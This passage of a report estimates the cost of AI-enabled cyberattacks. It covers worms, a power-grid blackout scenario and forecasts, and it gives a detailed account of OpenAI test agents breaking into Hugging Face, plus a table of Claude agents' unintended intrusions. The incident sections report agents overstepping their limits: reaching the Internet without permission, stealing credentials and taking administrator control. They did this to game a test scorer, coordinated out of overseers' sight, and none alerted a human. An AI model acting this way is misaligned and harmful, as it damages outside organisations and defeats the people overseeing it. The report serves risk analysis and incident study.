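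For worms, timing matters at least as much as cost. AI can help both sides find flaws faster, and it can help attackers write exploits and defenders write patches faster. It does less to get people to install patches. Mythos Preview produced demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Halstead and Righetti think it takes two weeks to three months for 90% of users of popular software to install a patch. If 400 million systems had a flaw, as with EternalBlue, 40 million would still be vulnerable at the end of that period.

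They therefore expect the release of a more capable model to increase the risk of worms for up to about three months. The longer-term effect is less clear. Developers have an advantage over attackers because they can use AI to remove flaws before releasing software, but the new software may take 6–12 months to start replacing the old.

The survey also covered two alternatives to releasing the model openly without safeguards. In one, people can use the model only through the company's own service, and the company trains it to refuse to find flaws or develop exploits. In the other, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted security organisations get the full model four months before everyone else.

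The median respondent in each group thought that either policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm compared with open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. They expected refusals to stop mainly less skilled hackers, and many worried that sophisticated attackers would steal the model and remove its safeguards. Several doubted that four months would be enough for defenders to fix everything they found.

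Anthropic did something similar to the second policy when it initially limited Mythos Preview to roughly 150 vetted organisations. How long this head start lasts depends partly on how quickly other developers catch up. The open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro took only five months to match Opus 4.5 on short tasks. So even if Anthropic never releases its model openly, defenders may not have much longer than they would in the survey's scenario.

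### Worms that need a model while they spread

A worm that AI only helped to build doesn't need a model to spread, so all the inference happens before the release.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a different kind of worm, which uses an AI model to work out how to attack each machine it reaches. Patching one flaw can stop a worm like WannaCry, but this worm could look for another flaw. The researchers withheld operational details and disclosed their results to the Canadian government. Scientific American reports that they kept the prototype in an isolated virtual environment.

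In the test, the worm spread through a network of varied devices by exploiting common vulnerabilities, according to PulseAugur's summary, *AI agents enable adaptive computer worms with zero marginal cost*. A worm that can do this may not need an elite exploit, which would remove the largest part of F. But the test doesn't show that the worm could get into well-maintained machines or avoid defenders looking for it.

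If a worm uses a model through an AI company's service, someone has to pay for every infection, and the company can cut off access. The prototype avoids this cost by running an open-weight model on the machines it has infected. But the best open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has, so the worm would have to find powerful machines or use a weaker model.

It would probably also spread more slowly, since a model needs time to investigate each target. Growing from one machine to a million takes about 20 doublings. At WannaCry's rate of one every 1.2 hours, that takes a day. If each doubling took ten hours (an invented figure), it would take more than eight days, giving defenders much more time to disconnect machines and block the worm.

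Neither design requires the attacker to buy much compute while the worm spreads, so the amount of compute a large attack uses is a poor guide to what the attacker spends. A worm that carries its own model might use an enormous amount of compute at its victims' expense, though they might notice their machines slowing down.

Cheap worms would also give careless people more opportunities to cause a disaster. Survey respondents thought less skilled attackers would be more likely to do massive damage by accident, because they would aim their worms badly. A worm that chooses its own methods would be even harder to aim, because its author couldn't test all its possible actions in advance.

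## An AI attack on the US power grid: GovAI's $100 billion scenario

A worm needs one scarce ingredient, an elite exploit, which AI may eventually supply. A long blackout is a better test of whether some large attacks stay expensive even with capable AI. GovAI studied a scenario in which an AI-enabled attack on the US power grid does $100 billion of damage, and found no single ingredient that would make the attack easy.

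### What a $100 billion blackout looks like

GovAI's estimate of 100 million people without power for roughly a week implies a cost of about $143 per person per day:

$100 billion / (100 million people × 7 days) ≈ $143

The American economy produces roughly $240 per person per day, so the blackout would cost about 60% of normal output. That seems reasonable, because some work continues without electricity and firms can make up some of the rest later, but spoiled goods and broken equipment add to the cost.

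A real blackout gives a similar figure. In April 2025 a grid failure that was not a cyberattack hit Spain and Portugal for less than a day. The Trumpet's *America's Cyber Insecurity* gives an unattributed estimate of $1.8 billion in damage. If the two countries' roughly 60 million people lost power for half a day on average, the cost was $60 per person per day. Americans produce about two and a half times as much per person, so the American equivalent would be $150. The inputs are too rough to expect such a close match.

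Other estimates are much higher. In a scenario from Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, a cyberattack leaves 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. without power, according to Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout*. The news report *Cyber Attack on Power Grid Could Cost $1 Trillion* puts the cost at $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. The lower figure is about $2,600 per person, which equals the cost of 18 days without power at GovAI's rate. But Lloyd's counted losses over five years, including damage to infrastructure and supply chains. At $2,600 per person, a blackout affecting 38 million people would cause about $100 billion of damage.

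*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares an AI disaster to Hurricane Maria, which did $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, or about $27,000 per resident. Parts of the island had no electricity for months. The storm also destroyed homes and closed ports, so this figure is a poor estimate of the cost of lost power alone.

At GovAI's rate, a week-long blackout would do $10 billion of damage if it affected 10 million people, and $1 billion if it affected one million.

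### The Ukrainian blackouts

On 23 December 2015 hackers attacked three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers, according to an analysis by SANS, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's centre for sharing threat information. The outages lasted one to six hours. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) says the attack affected more than 50 substations. OT Security Notes' *Ukraine Power Grid* (2026) describes it as the first publicly confirmed cyberattack to cause a power outage and attributes it to Sandworm, the Russian unit that later made NotPetya.

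Even if every customer affected by the 2015 attack had lost power for the full six hours, the total would be about 56,000 customer-days. GovAI's scenario involves 700 million person-days, about 12,000 times as much, which fits its statement that the scenario is four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. A customer is often a whole household, so counting 2.5 people for each would reduce the ratio to about 5,000. At GovAI's US cost per person-day, the 2015 attack would have done roughly $20 million of damage.

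That modest result took a lot of preparation. The hackers began studying the companies' systems about six months in advance and then struck all three within 30 minutes, according to Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*. The size of their team is not public. The closest description available is E-ISAC's phrase "highly structured and resourced", quoted in Lemos (2016), *Hackers Infiltrated Ukrainian Power Grid Months Before Cyber-Attack*. Robert Lee, who helped investigate, told WIRED that the attack's sophistication lay in its logistics, planning and operations, although people tend to look for it in the malware (remarks reproduced by OODA Loop).

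A second attack, a week before Christmas in 2016, hit a single transmission station north of Kyiv and cut off the equivalent of a fifth of the city's power capacity for about an hour, according to another WIRED report excerpted by OODA Loop. If a fifth of Kyiv's roughly three million people lost power, that was about 25,000 person-days, fewer than in 2015. But researchers suspected the attack was a dry run. *CRASHOVERRIDE Malware Overview* (Todros, 2018) summarises a talk in which Lee warned that the malware was scalable even though it had disrupted only one site. The hackers seem to have accepted a higher F to lower the cost of each later target. So attackers were trying to automate this work well before AI agents could help them.

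### Why one breakthrough isn't enough

GovAI considers two ways an attack on the grid could cost $100 billion. An attacker could physically damage critical equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout, in which one failure causes others, and then keep the power off. Neither has a single technical bottleneck like the elite exploit in Halstead and Righetti's study of worms. GovAI concludes that the limit on attackers is operational capacity, meaning the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

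In practice this requires enough people and time to get into each target, learn how its particular equipment works, and have everything ready at once. The campaigns against company websites don't have that last requirement, because thieves can break into one company after another and keep whatever they steal from each. Someone planning a vast blackout gains little from the first 20 targets until the others are ready, and has to stay hidden in all of them while waiting.

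If each target has a 1% chance per month of noticing the intruders (an invented rate), and one discovery alerts all the others, hackers who prepare for six months against three companies, as in Ukraine, have an 83% chance of staying hidden. With 100 companies, the chance falls to 0.2%. Assuming that one discovery alerts everyone is harsh on the hackers, since careful ones can make their break-ins difficult to connect, as the SolarWinds hackers did. But that takes extra work for every target.

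We can also make a rough budget. If ten people worked on the 2015 attack for six months (another invented figure), each of the three companies took 20 person-months. A hundred similar targets would take 2,000 person-months, or 333 people working for six months, and cost $20 million at the $10,000 monthly wage used earlier. That exceeds the budget of the fourth of RAND's five levels, but is only one five-thousandth of the damage. The attack would require a large and disciplined organisation, but a major state could easily afford it.

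The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a scenario in which losing a handful of transmission installations causes widespread outages. If that is right, an attacker may need far fewer than a hundred successes to start a large blackout. Keeping 100 million people without power for a week is much harder, because thousands of engineers would be working to restore it. In Ukraine, engineers restored power within hours by operating substations by hand, although the power companies' computer systems took months to recover.

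### What AI agents can supply

Operational capacity consists largely of skilled labour, which AI agents are supposed to provide. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of attacks and that frontier AI is removing that limit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) claims that AI could coordinate attacks on many targets at once. If both are right, the constraint GovAI identified may not last.

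The cost of computing is unlikely to prevent such an attack. The higher of the two May estimates for Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company network is $708 per success. At that rate, a hundred takeovers would cost about $71,000 in tokens. Real utilities are surely harder to take over, but even if each takeover cost a hundred times as much, the total would be about $7 million.

AI also seems to help attackers find weaknesses and understand equipment. In July 2026 the British energy minister Michael Shanks said that it lets fairly small groups find flaws that once took a state's resources and perhaps years to find, according to Oil Review's *ШІ прискорює пошук вразливостей енергосистеми для малих хакерських груп* (2026). *Time To Get Prepared?*, by the newsletter writer Snyder, describes a warning from five US agencies in August that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a family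 of Siemens industrial controllers. There were no reports of widespread outages. Getting into one exposed controller takes much less knowledge than predicting how an entire regional grid will behave in a failure.

Other things an attack needs are harder to get with more computing. An attacker can't always test a plan on the physical equipment it is meant to affect, and no amount of computing will connect a utility's isolated systems to the Internet. The AI's mistakes also matter more than they do in espionage. When Claude invented passwords during the 2025 campaign, the hackers lost some time, but in an attack on a hundred utilities, a similar mistake at one could expose the whole operation.

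Dubber and Lazar (2025) consider these obstacles less serious. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, they argue that specialised AI tools can already do every stage of an attack independently or nearly so, except the last, in which the attacker pursues the final objective. They think the main remaining problem is joining the tools into one reliable system. This closely resembles the problem GovAI calls the binding constraint, so they and GovAI disagree mainly about how soon someone will solve it. The progress of AI agents since 2025 supports Dubber and Lazar's view of the individual stages, but no public case yet shows agents running a coordinated operation against dozens of well-defended industrial targets.

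Agents could help the attacker a lot even if they did only part of the work. If they did 90% of the work in the invented budget, 33 people could finish it in six months for about $2 million plus the cost of tokens. If the original 333 people used agents to prepare in one month instead of six, their chance of staying hidden in all 100 companies would rise from 0.2% to 37%. By this reasoning, speed could help the attacker more than saving on wages. The conclusion about the attack's cost therefore depends on agents continuing to need a lot of human supervision.

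GovAI thinks AI that enabled less skilled attackers to do $100 billion of damage to the grid would probably create more serious dangers elsewhere, so the scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions against such an attack specifically. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, but the prospect of retaliation gives them strong reasons not to outside a war. GovAI suggests that $10 billion attacks, which appear qualitatively easier, may be more useful thresholds.

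Some companies have chosen lower or different thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Magic, another AI company, instead uses a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks. The invented example above would cross Magic's threshold even though the attack would still be too difficult for nearly everyone.

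### Could a blackout happen by accident?

An agent that accidentally left its test environment would be very unlikely to cause GovAI's scenario. It would have to secretly prepare attacks on many organisations and then obstruct repairs for a week. Mistaking a real network for the test network could explain one intrusion, but not sustained coordination towards an outcome the agent had no reason to pursue.

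A much smaller attack can cause a small outage. Iran-linked hackers reportedly shut down a British power plant for four days in 2026, according to Indian Defense News' *The UK Power-Grid Cyberattack Sends A Stark Warning To India* (2026). The plant was too small to endanger the wider grid. That attack was deliberate, but an AI agent with access to a plant's controls might cause a similar shutdown by accident.

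An attacker can also hit hundreds of sites without much coordination if they all use the same kind of vulnerable equipment. In October 2026 hackers tampered with refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling food and reportedly starting fires. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* says there is no confirmed evidence that AI was involved. Obsolete's *Will AI Break the Internet?* puts the damage at tens of millions of euros and says similar attacks followed in six more countries. Power companies' systems differ more from one another, so it is harder to repeat one attack across all of them.

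The Spanish blackout is more worrying, given the $1 billion threshold used here. Spain lost about 60% of its electricity within seconds, without an attack, and the estimated damage exceeded $1 billion. Grid operators plan for the loss of individual components, so an agent would need both access and bad luck to start something similar. But if the grid is already fragile, an initial failure can spread and cause most of the damage without any further action by the agent. The need for many coordinated steps is good protection against accidentally causing a week-long blackout for 100 million people, but much weaker protection against one that lasts a few hours and costs $1 billion.

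A very large accident could also happen if people prepared an attack on purpose and it started by mistake. Dubber and Lazar worry that states will build autonomous cyber weapons aimed at electricity, fuel and water, because threats to these services are useful for coercion. A state might even want a system that retaliates when its leaders can no longer give orders. People would already have supplied the access and coordination, so only the decision to attack would be accidental. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that there is no public evidence that anyone has deployed a fully autonomous weapon of this kind.

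### What forecasters expected

Forecasters have mostly given low odds to AI-driven attacks on infrastructure over short periods. On the forecasting site Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether a G20 country would suffer an infrastructure disaster by the end of 2024 that cost more than $1 billion and was widely blamed on an AI cyberattack. The 84 participants put the chance at 0.5%, and it did not happen. A broader Metaculus question from 2023, with the same deadline, covered any major cyberattack that made important use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its 132 forecasters put the chance at 0.4%, and that did not happen either.

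The third question required much less damage. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. A two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could count, and so could an attack in which AI only wrote the phishing emails. The 67 forecasters' final estimate was 4%, and the question resolved No.

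That 4% is the last forecast before the question closed, when almost no time remained for an attack. It therefore doesn't measure the risk over half a year, and may mostly reflect doubt about whether some earlier incident would qualify. The Metaculus figures also appear to be final forecasts. Forecasts from when the questions opened would be more informative.

The answer to the RAND question could also have been No even if a damaging cyberattack had occurred. The question excluded attacks by criminals without ties to a state, spying that disrupted nothing, and attacks outside 19 named countries. A repeat of Ukraine's 2015 blackout would not have counted, because Ukraine is not one of the 19. Nor would an accident caused by an AI company's agents. The answer also depended on what people had reported by the deadline, and an attack can stay hidden for months, as SolarWinds did.

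Six months without an attack would be weak evidence about the yearly risk, even if the question had been perfectly worded. A No over six months would be 97% likely if the chance of an attack were 5% a year, and 89% likely if it were 20%. The result is therefore only slight evidence for the lower rate, though it does count against the view that such attacks were nearly certain by mid-2026.

The longer-term forecasts on the Metaculus pages are less comforting, with an 80% chance that an AI malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and a 40% chance of at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. These questions cover every kind of malfunction, so they can't be read as forecasts of cyberattacks.

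Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that many AI industry insiders expect a major event sooner, within six to twelve months, and that company officials consider a cyberattack the most likely kind. They gave no probabilities, and OpenAI said it does not treat its planning scenarios as inevitable. Lee, who investigated the 2015 blackout, said in November 2026 that the situation is less serious than people like to imagine but worse than most of them realise, according to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, which cites the Financial Times. When Carnegie Mellon University researchers asked 18 grid security experts about four kinds of attack, their answers varied widely on how likely each one was and how much harm it would do.

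## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

Ten days after the deadline of the RAND forecasting question, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI asking them to. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

We know an unusual amount about this attack because outsiders examined the attacker's records. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August 2026. On the same day, two researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They drew on about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. OpenAI did not pay the researchers, but it could remove non-public information from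 their report, and it did remove the agents' token budgets from the text. Hugging Face also published a 23-page account, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026).

### Warnings before the attack

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an AI model can turn a given software flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI runs it without the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, so that it can measure their full hacking ability. The agents work in an environment with no direct Internet access. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with safeguards.

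Agents had been getting around their restrictions for months. In May, an agent that lacked a file for its training task left a note asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and wrote their own, and the notes grew into a message board that OpenAI had not planned. By 26 May some agents had reached the Internet without permission. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden Internet access.

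On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal service as a message board, and advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity caused that service to fail. A second alert followed on 5 July, and this time investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the routes it knew the agents had used. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand what the messages between agents meant, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

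OpenAI therefore had three warnings, about 46, 14 and 6 days before the break-in began. The last one showed that agents would take control of a system without permission, though none of the three concerned Hugging Face.

### From break-in to disclosure

Starting on 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. Each was supposed to work alone, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. By the evening of 8 July, agents had set up a new message board, and more than 50 were using it within a few hours. About 1,200 agents had joined by 13 July, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

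On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts that somebody had left exposed online, and shared them. Agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems the next day. Hundreds of others stopped their own work to help, and about 700 eventually took part. Agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after they first ran their own commands on those systems.

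Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down, but don't know what it was. The attack had already slowed considerably when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, so its defenders did not have to face the whole group for a full three days.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion from start to finish. Willison, a programmer and blogger, notes that Hugging Face did not yet know which AI model was behind it. OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data.

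OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face because the agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. An alert on 19 July led staff to the agents, and on 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It had taken OpenAI nine days to recognise that its own agents were responsible, compared with the roughly two days Hugging Face needed to stop the attack.

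Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune he was "not really sure" why any leading AI company wouldn't monitor its agents' logs constantly. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI tested its own claim and already knew what to look for. Staff also might not have acted on such an alert, since those who answered the June alert let the run continue.

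### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. To pass, an agent had to exploit its target through one particular flaw, which was impossible in some tasks. OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The true share of impossible tasks may be higher than 22%, since ExploitGym's creators estimate it at 30–40%.

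The agents soon found a way to work out the answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check how they had got each answer. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and much of the attack on Hugging Face was a search for information about this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI never ran such a check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

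In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models were looking for test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the scorer was more often the main motive. They examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, of which 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%.

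These percentages are rough because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. They also acknowledge that they might not have noticed if the model had misled them, which is a concern because it took part in the attack. Still, in both accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face in order to score well on a test.

Many agents joined without a clear idea of how the attack would help, because others had joined or to look for something useful to the group. Of 533 agents already using the message board, more than 90% took part. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

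OpenAI's training had encouraged this behaviour. The company had taught its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to unofficial channels. Training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing it found a way to copy the original and received the reward. OpenAI's review found that such cheating and unauthorised probing became more common during training runs that shaped the research model.

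### How well they worked together

GovAI concluded that the attacker's ability to coordinate many skills and targets would limit a vast attack on the power grid. The message board provides some evidence on whether agents can handle that coordination without human managers.

One agent assigned hundreds of jobs to other agents, which often passed on parts of those jobs. Agents created mailboxes and agreed on words for pausing or vetoing a plan. When an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then took over. Near the end, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically because one had accidentally impersonated another.

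The system often worked badly too. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when none of them replied. Others complained about duplicated work and agents that ignored requests to wait. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that a single agent probably wouldn't have reached, even over a long run, but they can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

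All this makes GovAI's constraint look weaker than it did but doesn't remove it. The agents concentrated on one company and could use each opening as soon as they found it. They did not have to stay hidden in dozens of organisations for months and then attack them all at once.

### In what sense it was an accident

The agents did not mistake Hugging Face for part of the test. In the records that Wijk and colleagues examined for this question, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and none concluded that it was allowed. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

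A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. The group also dropped a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset after one agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get into a system. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

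So the attack was deliberate on the agents' part but unintended on OpenAI's, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* calls it an accidental cyberattack.

Calling the incident an accident can understate OpenAI's part in it. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that people chose the goal, the test design, the tools, the compute and the permissions, even though nobody approved each of the models' actions. Sandworm probably foresaw some of the damage NotPetya did abroad, whereas there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI foresaw an attack on another company. After 5 July, though, such an attack was not hard to foresee, and OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The incident can still be called an accident, just as a factory explosion can be one even if the managers had seen the pressure rising and restarted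 the machines.

### What the attack cost

Nobody has published how many tokens the agents used or what those tokens cost. The closest thing is OpenAI's statement that its models "spent a substantial amount of inference compute", which Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) repeated. But that statement refers to the compute the agents used to get onto the Internet from inside the test environment. An ordinary attacker is already on the Internet, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of breaking into a company like Hugging Face.

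We can roughly estimate the cost by multiplying the number of agents by the hours each worked and a price per hour. About 700 agents took part. Most probably worked for around 17 hours, from the hour on 11 July when the most agents joined until early the next day, when many stopped. For an upper limit, we assume all 700 worked for three full days.

The price comes from expert estimates. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 3 million hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, would be worth $4–15 million, or $1.33 to $5 per GPU-hour. The table assumes that each agent used the equivalent of one GPU. That figure is invented, because a large model runs on many GPUs but also serves many agents at once.

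| | GPU-hours | Cost at $1.33 an hour | Cost at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: 700 agents for 17 hours | 11,900 | $16,000 | $60,000 |
| Attack: 700 agents for 72 hours | 50,400 | $67,000 | $252,000 |
| OpenAI's investigation, to early August | 3 million | $4 million | $15 million |

The attack therefore cost an estimated $16,000 to $250,000, or ten times that if each agent needed ten GPUs. Token prices give a similar result. AISI's figure is $85 for a run of 100 million tokens, so the total would be about $60,000 if each of the 700 agents used that many, but Wijk and colleagues say only that the records were often many millions of tokens long. Neither estimate includes the days agents spent before 11 July on other schemes, some of which helped the attack.

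A cost in this range falls within the third of RAND's five levels, which goes up to $1 million. A hobbyist could not easily afford it, but a criminal group could, and it is a trivial sum for a leading AI company.

The workload formula from the SolarWinds comparison also suggests that such an attack can be quick. With 700 agents working at human speed and putting all their effort into the attack, 10,000 hours of work would take:

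T = 10,000 / (700 × 1 × 1) ≈ 14 hours

The agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first commands inside Hugging Face to administrator-level access, but the match with the estimate is a coincidence. The 10,000 hours are a rough lower bound for well-defended targets, and nobody knows how Hugging Face compares. The assumption of human speed is also a guess. The formula leaves out the preparation before 11 July and applies only if the agents shared the work perfectly, whereas many of them repeated what others had done. Some steps also had to wait for earlier ones, however many agents were available.

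It is unclear whether people could have done this for less. Ten hackers working for a month would cost $100,000 at the wage used throughout this report, which is well within the range of costs for the agents. A small team would also waste less effort than 700 agents pursuing the same idea. But ten people could not have done a month's work in a day, and someone would have had to hire them and tell them what to attack.

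### How a granted budget hides an attack

When agents turned from their tasks to attack Hugging Face, they used tokens that OpenAI had already allotted to them, so the attack did not need to add to the cost of the test. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents (an invented figure that fits "tens of thousands"), the 700 attackers made up about 2% of them. Someone looking only at the total cost would not have noticed the attack.

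The alerts OpenAI has described came from unusual network activity, a service failure and odd account activity, not from the cost. This is a serious problem for the second step of the argument about accidents, which is that large-scale spending is either deliberate or noticed. In this case, deliberate spending led to an attack that was not deliberate.

A fixed budget also removes the usual reason to stop. A criminal gives up on a target when the expected gain no longer covers the cost. These agents had nothing to gain, since their answers would have passed anyway, but saving tokens seems to have brought them no benefit either. One of the main coordinators wrote, "We have [large budget] and can help broader ecosystem", with the exact amount removed before publication. For risky experiments, agents recruited others with little budget left, because those agents had less to lose.

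OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board the longer they were allowed to reason. A tighter limit on tokens might therefore have made the attack less likely, even if nobody was monitoring spending. It would also have made the test less useful. OpenAI wanted to measure the most the agents could do, so it gave some of them far more tokens than its public products allow.

### The cost of finding out what happened

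By early August OpenAI had used 3 million GPU-hours to investigate the attack, mostly on AI agents that searched more than 7 billion log entries. Forlini considers $7 million a safe estimate of the cost. If the estimates above are right, the investigation used 60 to 250 times as much computing as the attack.

Forlini points out that OpenAI could have taken the computing from its research budget, so it may not have spent that much extra money. In that case, its research was delayed instead. OpenAI stopped all training of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July, and in early August an OpenAI engineer said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

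The outside investigation was expensive too. In six days, Wijk and colleagues used free access to OpenAI's models that would have cost a customer about $400,000. At the 70% profit margin that Forlini cites, it cost OpenAI about $120,000, which may be more than the attack itself cost.

The investigation was so expensive partly because seven hundred agents can produce more text in a day than a team of people could read in months. The investigators had to rely on other agents to read it and check what they could. Cheap agents may therefore reduce the cost of an attack but not the cost of investigating it. The costs to Hugging Face and other affected companies are not public.

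### Was it a large attack?

The damage seems to have been limited. The agents ran code on 41 parts of the system that processes Hugging Face's datasets. They copied four private source code repositories, read some private data and took many credentials. They also proposed a change to one private repository, but the change never became part of any product. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. OpenAI reports that the agents also used four accounts on four other services, and that its own customers' data was not affected.

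Nobody has put a dollar value on Hugging Face's losses. At $15 million, the cost of OpenAI's investigation alone would be 1.5% of the $1 billion threshold for a large attack. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress two days after OpenAI's announcement, would require companies to report incidents that cause at least $100 million in damage. Even if this incident had caused that much damage, OpenAI might not have had to report it, because the bill covers only events outside structured testing.

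The attack shows that hundreds of agents can carry out a sustained break-in without anyone ordering it, which many people would have doubted a year earlier. It used many agents and perhaps a lot of compute but did not do much damage, so it can't show that a billion-dollar accident is possible.

The agents could have done more damage. They had the access to restart or delete some of Hugging Face's machines. One agent chose not to, and none had much reason to, since damaging the company would not have improved a test score. That is part of why the damage was limited, and a different task might have given them a reason to change or destroy something. Many developers also download models and software from Hugging Face, so malicious code placed there could spread to their companies, as NotPetya spread through a trusted supplier. It isn't clear, though, that the agents could have altered the public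 models.

### Were the conditions exceptional?

OpenAI describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. When it reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's production safeguards would also have flagged the tasks as unsafe before an agent could start on them.

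This is good evidence that ordinary use is much safer than these tests, but even a hundredfold lower rate could produce many attackers if enough agents are running. If 700 out of 30,000 agents joined the attack, a hundredth of that rate is about 230 in every million. The comparison is crude, because most customers don't ask agents to hack anything, and a few scattered agents would have trouble finding each other.

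The conditions were also more common inside OpenAI than the word "outlier" suggests. Agents had built message boards and reached the Internet in training runs since May. The 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems involved agents running on a different internal model, although material left behind by earlier agents helped them. Impossible tasks are also hard to avoid. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem has an intended solution.

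Other AI companies also need to know how well their models can hack, and they couldn't learn this from a test with the safeguards on. They are likely to keep giving capable agents hard tasks, large budgets and few restrictions. Forlini reports that when Anthropic checked its own tests after the breach, it found three unrelated cases in which its AI had broken into outside systems.

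## Other unintended intrusions by AI agents in 2026

Anthropic's three cases belong to a series of smaller incidents that came to light in the months after the Hugging Face breach. None caused anywhere near a billion dollars of damage, but there were enough of them, at enough organisations, to raise the question of how often AI agents attack by accident and whether cheaper computing will make such accidents more common.

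### The incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs (each a single attempt by an agent at one task) in which Claude might have reached the Internet. The review found three incidents in which Claude broke into a real organisation. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from a set of runs that its first search had missed. All four happened in hacking tests built by Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no Internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

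The UK's AI Security Institute also had an incident in July, during a test in which staff had turned on Internet access so that agents could download tools. The table lists these cases and one from everyday life, in which a man asked an AI agent to book him a gym class.

| Agent | When | Setting | Scale | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Hacking test, Internet access by mistake | 1 run | Broke into outside systems; few details public |
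| Claude Opus 4.7 | April–July | Hacking test, Internet access by mistake | 4 runs against one company | Took login credentials and user data, deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April–July | Hacking test, Internet access by mistake | 1 run; malicious software ran on 15 outside systems | Got into a security company's database |
| Anthropic research model | April–July | Hacking test, Internet access by mistake | 1 run; scanned about 9,000 targets | Broke into one company's application |
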